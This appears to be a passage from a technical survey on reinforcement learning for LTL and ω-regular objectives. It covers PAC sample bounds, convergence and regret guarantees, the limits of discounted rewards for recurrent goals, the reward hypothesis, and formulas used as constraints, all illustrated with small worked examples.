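According to *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Fu and Topcu's method also depends on a mixing time, which is the number of steps a policy needs before its average reward is within ε of the long-run value. Other algorithms use other measures of time. For the original mirror-image pair with p = one in a million and ε = 0.1, the main quantities are:

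| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum transition probability | The smallest positive probability | 0.000001 |
| ε-return mixing time | Steps until the average reward is within ε of its long-run value | About 10 million |
| ε-recurrence time | Steps until a run shows, with probability 1 − ε, where it has settled | About 2.3 million |
| Expected conditional distance | Average steps to the target under a best policy | 1 million |

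Each of the three times grows in proportion to 1/p. A sample bound that is allowed to depend on one of them can therefore grow as p shrinks, which the ordinary PAC standard forbids.

### The recurrence time

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) introduced the ε-recurrence time in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. For a memoryless policy, this is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps makes two visits to every state of a set in which it can settle permanently. The environment's ε-recurrence time is the largest such value among all deterministic memoryless policies.

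The run has to visit every state in the set and then visit them all again. The run a, a, b, b visits both states twice, but it does not show that b leads back to a. Two full rounds show that every state in the set can be reached from every other.

For a single policy, knowing T is enough to estimate the satisfaction probability. The learner samples runs of T steps, identifies the set in which each run seems to have settled, and counts the runs whose set satisfies the goal. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, 600 runs give an estimate within 0.10 of the truth. Half of this error comes from stopping after T steps, and the other half from taking only 600 runs.

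If the learner knows p_min but not T, it can use the bound

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

The bound allows for a worst case in which the run has to follow a path through all the states and each step has probability p_min, so it can be far too high. In the mirror-image pair with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it gives about 18 million steps, but the true value is about 230.

### The ω-PAC algorithm

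Perez and colleagues use T in an algorithm called ω-PAC. It is based on R-max, an algorithm for rewards that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2003. The learner works on the product MDP and treats a state-action pair as known once it has sampled the pair k times, where

k = |S|²T² · ln(2|S||A|/δ) / (2ε²).

It then proceeds as follows:

1. It builds a model of the product. Known pairs get the transition frequencies that the learner has observed. Every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state in which the goal counts as satisfied.
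2. It computes a best memoryless policy for this model.
3. It resets the real environment, follows the policy for T steps and updates its counts.
4. It repeats these steps until every pair is known in all the states that the policy can reach within T steps in the model. It then returns the policy.

The imaginary state makes the learner explore. Because the model gives unknown pairs the highest possible value, its estimate for the best policy is never too low by more than the errors in the known pairs. If the current policy is actually poor, its high value in the model must come from unknown pairs, so it has a good chance of trying one within T steps. Each pair can remain unknown for only k visits, which limits how many runs use poor policies.

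The choice of k ensures that, with high probability, every known transition probability is within ε/(|S|T) of the true one. Over T steps, these errors change the probability of reaching any set by at most ε. Runs that have not settled by step T add at most 2ε to this error. A policy's value in the model is therefore within 3ε of its true value, and the returned policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

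While it runs, the algorithm also produces a policy at every step. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of steps at which this policy is more than 9ε below the best is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order

|S|³|A|T³/ε⁴.

This bound is polynomial in T but still loose. In the mirror-image pair, T is proportional to 1/p, so dividing p by 10 makes the bound about 1,000 times larger, although the learner needs only about 10 times as many samples.

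Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a recurrent goal, GF s ∧ GF g, in a small grid with a trap. Each of the four diagonal actions moves the agent in one of two directions with probability 0.4 each and leaves it in place with probability 0.2. The product has 12 states and a recurrence time of 19 steps. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a k of about 71 million samples for each of the 48 state-action pairs, or 3.4 billion in total, and the program took about 40 minutes. The theorem still guarantees only a policy within 6ε = 0.30 of the best, but every run the team observed returned an optimal policy.

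In a second experiment, the agent moved along a chain of states and could try to leave for an accepting state, with a chance of success that halved from one state to the next. The experiment tested several values of k, with 20 runs for each, and values far below the theoretical one were usually enough. Neither example contains the extremely rare events that make T large, so the experiments show that the bound is loose in easy cases but do not test hard ones.

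### Expected distance to the target

The recurrence time covers every deterministic memoryless policy, including useless ones that take very long to settle. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) uses a quantity that depends only on the optimal policies. The expected conditional distance (ECD) of a policy is the average number of steps it takes to reach the target, counting runs that never reach it as 0. The ECD of an environment is the smallest ECD among its optimal policies. The older stochastic shortest path measure counts a failed run as infinitely long, so it is infinite whenever a policy can fail.

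If the ferry at the river comes with probability 0.001 at each step, the best policy is to wait, which takes 1,000 steps on average, so the ECD is 1,000. By Markov's inequality, if successful runs take L steps on average, at most a fraction ε of them take longer than L/ε steps. For L = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the learner can therefore replace "reach b" with "reach b within 20,000 steps" and lower the probability of success by at most 0.05. The new goal is finitary, so an agent can learn it with a fixed number of samples.

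Svoboda and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the ECD. In their environment, the agent needs ℓ − 1 steps on average to reach a state with two actions, one leading to the target and the other to a trap. Until it gets there, it can only guess which is which. For any δ below 1/2, any learner has a probability of at least δ of outputting at least ½(1 − 2δ)(ℓ − 2) bad policies. For ℓ = 1,002 and δ = 0.1, that is 400 bad policies. The ECD can be very large even in a small environment. If each of n steps towards the target succeeds with probability p and otherwise sends the agent back to the start, the ECD is at least 1/pⁿ.

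The team calls the ECD an external parameter because a user can choose ℓ without knowing anything about the environment. The algorithm looks for the best policy among those with an ECD of at most ℓ, but if ℓ is too low, this is no longer the original goal. At the river, waiting for the ferry always succeeds. With ℓ = 100, the robot can wait for a while and then jump, but no permitted policy succeeds with probability above about 0.91. Palasamudram and colleagues' 2026 paper, which all three of these researchers co-wrote, lists the expected distance among the internal parameters of the environment that a learner typically does not know. "Internal" is the better description for a user who wants F b itself.

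Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, extend the method to two-player games in which one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent it. Each player sees the state only on their own turn, and the two learning algorithms do not communicate. The ECD is hard to define in this setting. In the paper's example, the opponent can end the game with an action that leads to the target with probability 0.8, or stall with an action that leads there with probability 0.001 per step. Stalling works better for the opponent over 100 steps, but loses with certainty in the long run. Five natural definitions of the ECD give a value of at most 2 here, which would suggest a much shorter horizon than the game needs. The paper's definition gives 1,001. It allows the opponent any strategy, requires the first player to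 respond in a way that maximizes the probability of reaching the target, and averages only over runs that reach it. The sample bound is polynomial, but it grows with the seventh power of the ECD and with 1/ε¹⁰.

For recurrent goals, knowing the ECD is not enough. Suppose an agent with the goal GF b can stay in its room or move permanently to a second one, and b holds in both. One of the rooms leaks into a dead end with probability η per step. A component where b can hold forever is at most one step away, so the ECD is at most 1 for every η. But the learner needs about 1/η samples to find out which room leaks. The recurrence time reflects this difficulty, because the policy of staying in the leaky room takes about 1/η steps to settle in the dead end. To use the ECD for GF b, the learner also has to know either which transitions are possible or p_min.

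### Convergence through a series of discounted problems

A learner without such knowledge can still succeed in the limit. Alur and colleagues asked in their Open Problem 4 whether this is possible for all of LTL. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that it is, by combining its translation into average rewards with a new learning algorithm for such rewards.

The algorithm runs in stages k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. In stage k, it calls any PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with these settings:

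- discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k
- permitted error 1/k
- permitted failure probability 1/k²

The proof has to show that the stages eventually stop producing wrong policies. It relies on Blackwell optimal policies, which maximize the discounted return for every γ above the Blackwell discount factor and have the best average reward. The learner does not know this threshold, but the discount factor 1 − 1/k exceeds it at some stage.

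The permitted error also stops mattering after some stage. If a policy's average reward is g below the best, its discounted return is lower by roughly g/(1 − γ) = gk. This loss grows with k, while the permitted error shrinks. Since there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, from some stage on every policy with a lower average loses more than 1/k, and a successful stage can return only policies with the best average. The argument applies only if the discounted algorithm returns deterministic policies. Randomized policies that take a useless action with probability 1/k² in stage k could stay within the permitted error at every stage without ever being exactly optimal.

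In the river example, if the ferry comes with probability 0.001, waiting beats jumping only when γ is above about 0.99989, which first happens at k = 8,992. If the probability is one in a million, this first happens at about k = 9 million.

Individual stages can still fail by chance. The expected number of failures is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6,

or about 1.64. An expected number can be finite only if the number itself is finite with probability 1, so from some stage on, all stages succeed. This would not follow from a failure probability of 1/k, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit.

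Brafman and Tennenholtz had already suggested another way to do without prior knowledge, by running R-max with increasing guesses for the mixing time. For a fixed ε, this gives near-optimal policies in the limit. Exact optimality also requires shrinking ε, but the mixing time depends on ε, and it is unclear whether the guesses would grow fast enough to match it.

### Guessing the smallest probability

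The discounted problems approach the goal through a parameter, γ, that has no meaning in the environment itself. Palasamudram and colleagues propose an algorithm for reachability that guesses p_min instead. In stage k, its guess for p_min, its permitted error and its permitted failure probability are all 2⁻ᵏ. Each stage has these steps:

1. The learner simulates a number N_k of runs. At each step, it takes the action that looked best in the previous stage or, with a fixed probability μ, a random one. A run stops when it reaches the target or appears to be stuck in a loop.
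2. From the observed frequencies, the learner calculates a low estimate of each transition probability.
3. It looks for end components in the transitions it has seen. It accepts one if it has tried each of its actions so often that an exit with probability 2⁻ᵏ would almost certainly have shown up.
4. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state. The probability that the low estimates leave over counts as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper one.
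5. It returns a deterministic memoryless policy based on these bounds.

The bounds would not meet without step 3. Suppose the first action leads with probability 1/2 to the target and otherwise to a pair of states that lead only to each other. Repeated updates leave each state's lower bound at 0 and upper bound at 1, so the bounds for the start stay at 0.5 and 1. Once the learner merges the pair into one state that cannot reach the target, both bounds for the start become 0.5.

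A guess that is too high leads to the wrong policy. At the river in stage 5, the guess is 1/32, so after 146 steps without a ferry, the robot concludes with 99% confidence that none exists. If the ferry comes with probability 0.001 per step, the robot sees none in that time with probability 0.86, and it then jumps. In stage 10, the guess is 1/1,024, which is below the true value. The robot then needs 4,714 steps without a ferry to reach the same conclusion, and the probability of seeing none for that long is below 0.01.

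Once the guess 2⁻ᵏ is at most p_min, a large enough N_k makes the policy returned at stage k near-optimal with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Once the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best and next-best values of such policies, a near-optimal policy must be optimal. In the river example, the gap is 0.1, so the error is small enough from stage 4 on. The guess is small enough from stage 10 on. From then on, the probability that stage k fails to return an optimal policy is at most 2⁻ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and all later policies are optimal.

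*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* already states in Theorem 16 that, from some finite stage on, every policy is exactly optimal, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as proving only that the values converge and present their own result as stronger. Their 2026 paper adds an account of when that stage comes, in terms of the environment's probabilities, and a working implementation.

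The account is mostly of theoretical use. If all probabilities are fractions and D is the largest common denominator for any one action in any one state, the gap is at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

For the river, with four states, two actions and D = 1,000, this gives about 10⁻⁵⁵, which puts the last necessary stage at 184 instead of 10. The proof also uses an extremely large number of runs, because it allows for a transition that appears in a single run with probability only (μ · 2⁻ᵏ/|A|)^|S|. For the river in stage 10, with μ = 0.1, this probability is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

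The published algorithm handles reachability and would need changes to handle GF b. With the scheme that ends runs at random at accepting visits, the learner would also have to raise ζ from stage to stage, because the scheme works only if ζ is close enough to 1. Alternatively, the learner could use the end components it finds in each stage to decide which states to aim for.

### Why the learner cannot tell that it has finished

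The last wrong stage depends on p_min and on the gap between policies, which the learner doesn't know. The river example shows that even a cleverer learner could not reliably announce when it has passed that stage. Suppose the ferry never comes, and a learner announces within N steps, with probability at least 0.9, that jumping is definitely the best policy. If the ferry instead comes with a probability far below 1/N, the learner almost certainly sees the same data, so it wrongly makes the same announcement with nearly the same probability.

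The value bounds do not help, because they are reliable only if the current guess is at most p_min. In practice, a user has to stop after some number of stages and hope the environment has no decisive event rarer than the last guess.

Palasamudram and colleagues tested a practical version of the algorithm on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each and a 36-hour limit. The policies reached their final success probability at a median stage of 2 and an average of 2.3. In a benchmark based on the dining philosophers problem, where several processes compete for shared resources, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the value bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

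The researchers conclude that the gaps between policies are larger in practice than in the worst case. The results also reflect the choice of benchmarks. In stage 2, the guess for p_min is 1/4, so a learner that succeeds there hardly needs to notice rare events to choose well. In the Zeroconf benchmark, the best success probability is 0, so every policy is optimal. None of the benchmarks tests a case like the slow ferry, where the early stages favour the wrong action.

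### Regret during learning

Convergence in the limit puts no bound on how badly the agent behaves in the meantime. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure this with regret. If the agent follows policy πₖ in episode k, its regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (V* − V(π₁)) + (V* − V(π₂)) + … + (V* − V(π_K)),

where V* is the highest satisfaction probability. An algorithm is regret-free if R(K)/K, the average loss per episode, approaches 0.

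The method assumes that the learner knows a lower limit on p_min and can return to the initial state. It first learns which transitions are possible, then finds the maximal end components of the product, meaning those that no larger one contains. It sorts them into accepting and non-accepting ones, which turns the LTL goal into "reach an accepting component and avoid the others". For this new goal, every episode follows the same pattern:

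1. The learner collects all the environments that are compatible with its data at the chosen confidence level.
2. It picks the environment and the policy that together give the highest probability of success.
3. It follows the policy until it reaches the goal or a deadline passes. If it enters a bad component, it returns to the start and continues.

The deadline for episode k is the number of steps after which, in the optimistic model, the probability that the agent has not reached the goal is at most 1/√k. The agent misses few deadlines, and they grow only logarithmically with k, so the total regret after K episodes grows like √K, up to logarithmic factors. For large K, running a hundred times as many episodes reduces the bound on the average regret per episode to about a tenth.

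Rare events make the constants large here too. The proof limits the deadlines by a number proportional to 1/p_min^|S|. For 17 states and p_min = 0.01, this limit is already above 10³⁴. The learner does not have to rely on it, because the regret bound uses the longest deadline so far, which the learner can observe. Learning which transitions are possible is harder to speed up. Majumdar and colleagues' bound for this part contains a factor of about 1/p_min^(4|S|), which is exponential in the number of states, although they call this part polynomial.

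Sorting the components works for GF b, but the published test is too strict for some other goals. It rejects any maximal component that contains a state an accepting run may visit only finitely often. Suppose the goal is FG upright and the agent can drop the pendulum and raise it again at will. The maximal component then includes the fallen position, so the test rejects the component, although the agent could keep the pendulum up forever. The learner would have to look for smaller accepting components inside the maximal one.

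In the experiments, the agent had to cross a grid without touching the walls. Over ten runs on a grid with 17 states, the average regret fell sharply within the first few episodes. On a smaller grid, the method also converged much faster than ω-PAC, probably because it uses its data from the start, while ω-PAC waits until it has k samples of a pair. The team gave the learner the possible transitions in advance, so the experiments did not test the most demanding part of the method. They also did not include a recurrent goal.

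### Regret against convergence

The two groups disagree about whether a convergence guarantee or a regret guarantee is more valuable. Majumdar and colleagues argue that convergence gives no information about performance during learning. Palasamudram and colleagues call regret guarantees significantly weaker than convergence, because a regret-free algorithm may choose bad policies infinitely often.

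The second claim is correct but limited. Suppose an agent uses the worst possible policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy in all others. Its regret after K episodes is at most √K. After a million episodes, it has used the worst policy 1,000 times and its average loss is at most 0.001, but it will never stop making mistakes.

But regret depends on the policies that the agent follows, whereas the convergence result concerns the policies that the algorithm returns. The 2026 algorithm keeps taking random actions with probability μ in its simulated runs. With μ = 0.1, a robot that has correctly decided to wait for the ferry still jumps with probability 0.05 at each step. It therefore nearly always jumps before a ferry comes and succeeds with probability 0.902 instead of 1. This loss of almost 0.1 per run persists, so the algorithm is not regret-free unless μ shrinks over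 time. This does not matter when training in a simulator, but a real robot would keep falling into the river.

If p_min is known, the user can decide when to stop from a regret bound. If the average regret after K episodes is at most 0.005, a policy chosen at random from those K has at most a 10% chance of being more than 0.05 worse than the best policy. For episodes of limited length, a regret bound therefore gives a PAC guarantee. Since no PAC guarantee for GF b can hold for every environment of a given size, no such regret bound can either. A convergence guarantee doesn't require knowing p_min, but the user can't use it to decide when to stop.

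## What standard reinforcement learning can and cannot say about recurrent goals

In many environments, a suitable discounted reward makes it optimal for an agent to keep returning to a place for ever. But no single discounted reward can rank policies by their probability of endless return in every environment.

### A discounted agent that never stops

Take the building with two rooms and a corridor, where every move succeeds. A reward machine remembers which room the robot visited last and pays 1 when the robot enters the other one. The first room it enters also earns 1. Getting from one room to another takes two steps, so no policy can earn more than one reward every two steps. A robot that starts in the corridor and alternates between the rooms earns this maximum from the beginning, for a return of

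1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).

Any pause or repeated visit delays all later rewards, so alternating forever is best for every γ between 0 and 1, even 0.1. The robot keeps alternating even though distant rewards have a tiny weight, because at step 1,000,000 the discount multiplies the value of every option by the same number, which leaves their ranking the same as at the start.

The machine's memory is essential because, if the robot earned 1 for entering either room, both alternating and going to room a every time would be optimal.

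A low γ can cause mistakes even in a deterministic environment. Suppose one door leads straight to b and then to a dead end, while another leads to a loop that visits b every tenth step. With a reward of 1 per visit, the agent chooses the loop only if γ⁹ + γ¹⁰ > 1, which requires a γ above about 0.93. Still, one γ is enough for all deterministic environments of a given size, because there are only finitely many of them. Each has a Blackwell discount factor, so the designer can choose a γ above the largest of these factors.

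Random faults remove this option. Suppose the robot can travel between the rooms by a safe route that takes ten steps or by a shortcut that takes two. On each trip, the shortcut has a 1% chance of breaking the robot for good. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the end of each successful trip, the two routes compare as follows:

| Route | Discounted return | Probability of alternating for ever |
|---|---|---|
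| Safe route | 9.6 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 33.0 | 0 |

The agent takes the shortcut and completes 99 trips on average before it breaks. With γ = 0.999 it would take the safe route, but it would prefer the shortcut again if the shortcut broke the robot only once in 10,000 trips. Redesigning the reward does not solve the problem in general. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward machine preserves the best policies for every choice of transition probabilities.

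### Why the return and the goal come apart

No finite beginning affects whether GF b is true, but the discounted return depends almost entirely on the beginning. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and all steps after the first 1,000 are together worth at most

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ · 100 ≈ 0.0043.

Yang and colleagues cite the common intuition that discounted objectives "effectively terminate". The steps that determine the return thus have no bearing on the recurrent goal.

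Discounting still works in the building because a policy's first few steps show what it will do for ever. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy with finite memory eventually repeats a combination of environment state and memory state, and from then on it follows the same cycle for ever. The building has three states and the reward machine has three ("no room yet", "last in a" and "last in b"), so a policy that uses only this memory must repeat a combination within nine steps.

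A rare fault breaks this connection. A robot that takes the shortcut has a 90% chance of completing ten perfect trips in a row, and those trips look the same as the start of an endless patrol. Discounted LTL has the same weakness, so 300 steps of b followed by none could score higher than visiting b every ten steps forever.

### Making one policy best and ranking them all

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish two senses in which a reward can express a task. In the weaker sense, the reward only has to make the desired policy optimal. Such a reward is easy to construct for any deterministic memoryless policy by assigning 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action. In the stronger sense, the reward must rank all policies as the task does. Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger sense because learning algorithms rarely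 find an optimal policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of suboptimal policies matters.

By this standard, discounted rewards can fail on a recurrent goal even in a single environment that the designer knows completely. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives, checking for each pair whether one can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can. One of its proofs uses an environment with two states. In the first state, the agent can stay or leave for the second, where it remains for ever. A memoryless policy leaves the first state with a fixed probability α at each step.

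Subramani and colleagues use the goal "never enter the second state", but the goal "be in the first state infinitely often" gives the same ranking. If α is 0, the agent satisfies it with certainty. If α is above 0, however small, the agent eventually leaves with probability 1 and fails. With a reward of 1 for each step in the first state and γ = 0.99, the values are:

| Chance α of leaving at each step | Discounted return | Satisfaction probability |
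|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 99.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reward correctly identifies the best policy, but a learner that accepts a 1% loss in return may settle on α = 0.0001, which is certain to fail.

No other discounted reward gives the right ranking, with or without a reward machine. The goal ranks all policies with α above 0 equally, so the reward would have to give them all the same return. The return changes continuously with α, so the policy with α = 0 would then have that return too, although the goal ranks it higher. The limit-average return can jump at α = 0, and limit-average rewards express this ranking exactly.

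### The reward hypothesis

These limits bear on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested whether Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, can express every task. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of finite runs. For each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward expresses. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given environment or show that none exists.

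One counterexample has two states with the same two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses different actions in the two states. Suppose every policy visits both states, and some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies, which choose the same action in both states, are also optimal.

Making the reward depend on the previous action solves this problem, just as memory solves the problem of alternating between rooms, but it does not help with the shortcut or the two-state environment. Abel and colleagues therefore found a different limit from the one that affects recurrent goals, and they left tasks stated in LTL to future work.

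Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly which conditions make the hypothesis true. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. An agent prefers one policy to another if, from some number of steps on, it always prefers the histories that the first policy produces. The preference must satisfy five axioms, four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

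- Completeness: the agent can compare any two distributions, although it may be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B in equal proportion with the same third option does not change their order.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
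- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t), which may vary from step to step, such that the utility u of a history satisfies

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

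with u = 0 for the empty history. Since γ(t) may be 1, their result also covers average rewards.

This equation clearly separates temporal goals that fit it from those that don't, although the following analysis is deduced from the theorem and is not in the paper. F b fits, with r = 1 and γ = 0 for a step at b, and r = 0 and γ = 1 for every other step. A history then has utility 1 if it contains b and 0 otherwise. At the original river, waiting for the ferry overtakes jumping after 2,302 steps, so the agent correctly waits. G safe also fits, with a reward of −1 and γ = 0 at the first unsafe step.

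GF b is neither true nor false of a finite history, so it violates the assumption that goals are preferences over finite histories. It is still compatible with expected utility theory. If each whole run has utility 1 when it satisfies GF b and 0 when it doesn't, a policy's expected utility equals its probability of satisfying GF b, so the first four axioms hold for whole runs.

Adding a step to the front of a run never changes whether GF b is true, so the fifth axiom also holds for whole runs, but only with γ(t) = 1. For a run that violates the goal, the equation becomes 0 = r(t) + γ(t) · 0, so r(t) = 0. For a run that satisfies it, the equation becomes 1 = 0 + γ(t) · 1, so γ(t) = 1. Every reward is therefore 0, and runs that satisfy the goal get the same total reward as runs that violate it. With a discount below 1, the goal breaks the fifth axiom as well.

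The translation of LTL into average rewards avoids this problem by instead rewarding membership of a suitable end component in the machine's record. It gets the best policies right but not the whole ranking, because a policy can satisfy the goal yet earn nothing if it keeps departing from the prescribed actions.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled" by Bowling and colleagues, but it is settled only for goals that meet their assumptions. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call the rule that links preferences between policies to preferences between outcomes "just one choice" and expect others to be worth exploring, and recurrent goals are a good reason to explore them.

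### When discounting states the aim better

One defence of discounting is that no robot runs for ever. Suppose a robot's work ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. It is still working at step t with probability γᵗ, so the expected total of its undiscounted rewards is exactly the discounted return. With γ = 0.99, it works for 100 steps on average and completes an average of 33 trips by the shortcut or 9.6 by the safe route, so the shortcut may well be the right choice. The literal goal of alternating for ever has probability 0 under every policy, so it cannot help the designer choose between them.

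Promptness also matters in many tasks, but GF b holds however long the gaps between visits are. With a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.99, counting from the first visit, a loop that returns every 2 steps has a value of 50.3 and one that returns every 1,000 steps has a value of 1.0. Subramani and colleagues point out that no LTL formula can put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment, because each policy produces one run and the formula is either true or false of it. Average rewards, in turn, cannot distinguish policies that differ only at the beginning.

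The reply is convincing when γ describes something real about the task, such as the chance that the work will end or the loss from delay. It is much weaker when the designer chooses γ to make learning easier. Using γ = 0.99 for a robot that should work for ten million steps means planning as if it will work for 100. A sum of rewards is also a poor fit for a goal such as recharging, where many early visits to the charger do not make up for a missed one later.

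### The formula as a constraint

The designer can also combine a formula with a discounted reward, requiring the agent to satisfy the formula and using the reward to choose among the policies that do. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* gives a method for known environments that finds a policy with the highest discounted reward among those that satisfy the formula with probability 1.

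One method uses occupancy measures, which record how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state. A discounted measure gives the expected reward, and a second measure is used to check whether the policy satisfies the formula. Both lead to linear constraints, and yes-or-no variables ensure that the two measures describe the same policy. The result is a mixed integer linear program, which standard software can solve.

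In the building with the shortcut, the constraint changes the robot's choice. Even one trip by the shortcut has a 1% chance of ending the patrol, so the robot must always take the safe route. If the designer required a probability of only 0.9, the robot could take the shortcut for its first ten trips and the safe route after that, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904.

The constraint does not limit how long the robot can delay. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it waits in the corridor and nothing elsewhere, but must alternate between the rooms for ever with probability 1. If it waits for 1,000 steps before setting off, its return is within 0.0043 of the largest possible. Waiting longer always increases the return slightly, but waiting for ever breaks the constraint, so there is no best policy. If the robot is limited to deterministic memoryless policies in the product, and at least one of them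 meets the constraint, then a best one exists because there are only finitely many. A designer who cares about delay can instead add a limit on the time between visits.

A constraint and a reward usually cannot be combined into a single reward. Skalse and Abate prove this for an agent that must maximize one discounted return while keeping another at or above a minimum. The exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies the same way or when the constraint makes no difference.

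Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can break the axioms of independence and continuity. Continuity fails, for example, when a formula must hold with probability 1. Suppose plan A satisfies the formula for certain and earns 50, plan B satisfies it for certain and earns 10, and plan C always fails. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any mixture with a chance of C breaks the constraint and is worse than B, while A on its own is better. Treating GF b as a strict constraint beside a reward is therefore inconsistent with expected utility, although maximizing the probability of GF b is consistent with it.

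A constraint is also no easier to learn than the formula itself. In the mirror-image environments for GF b, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to determine which action satisfies the constraint.
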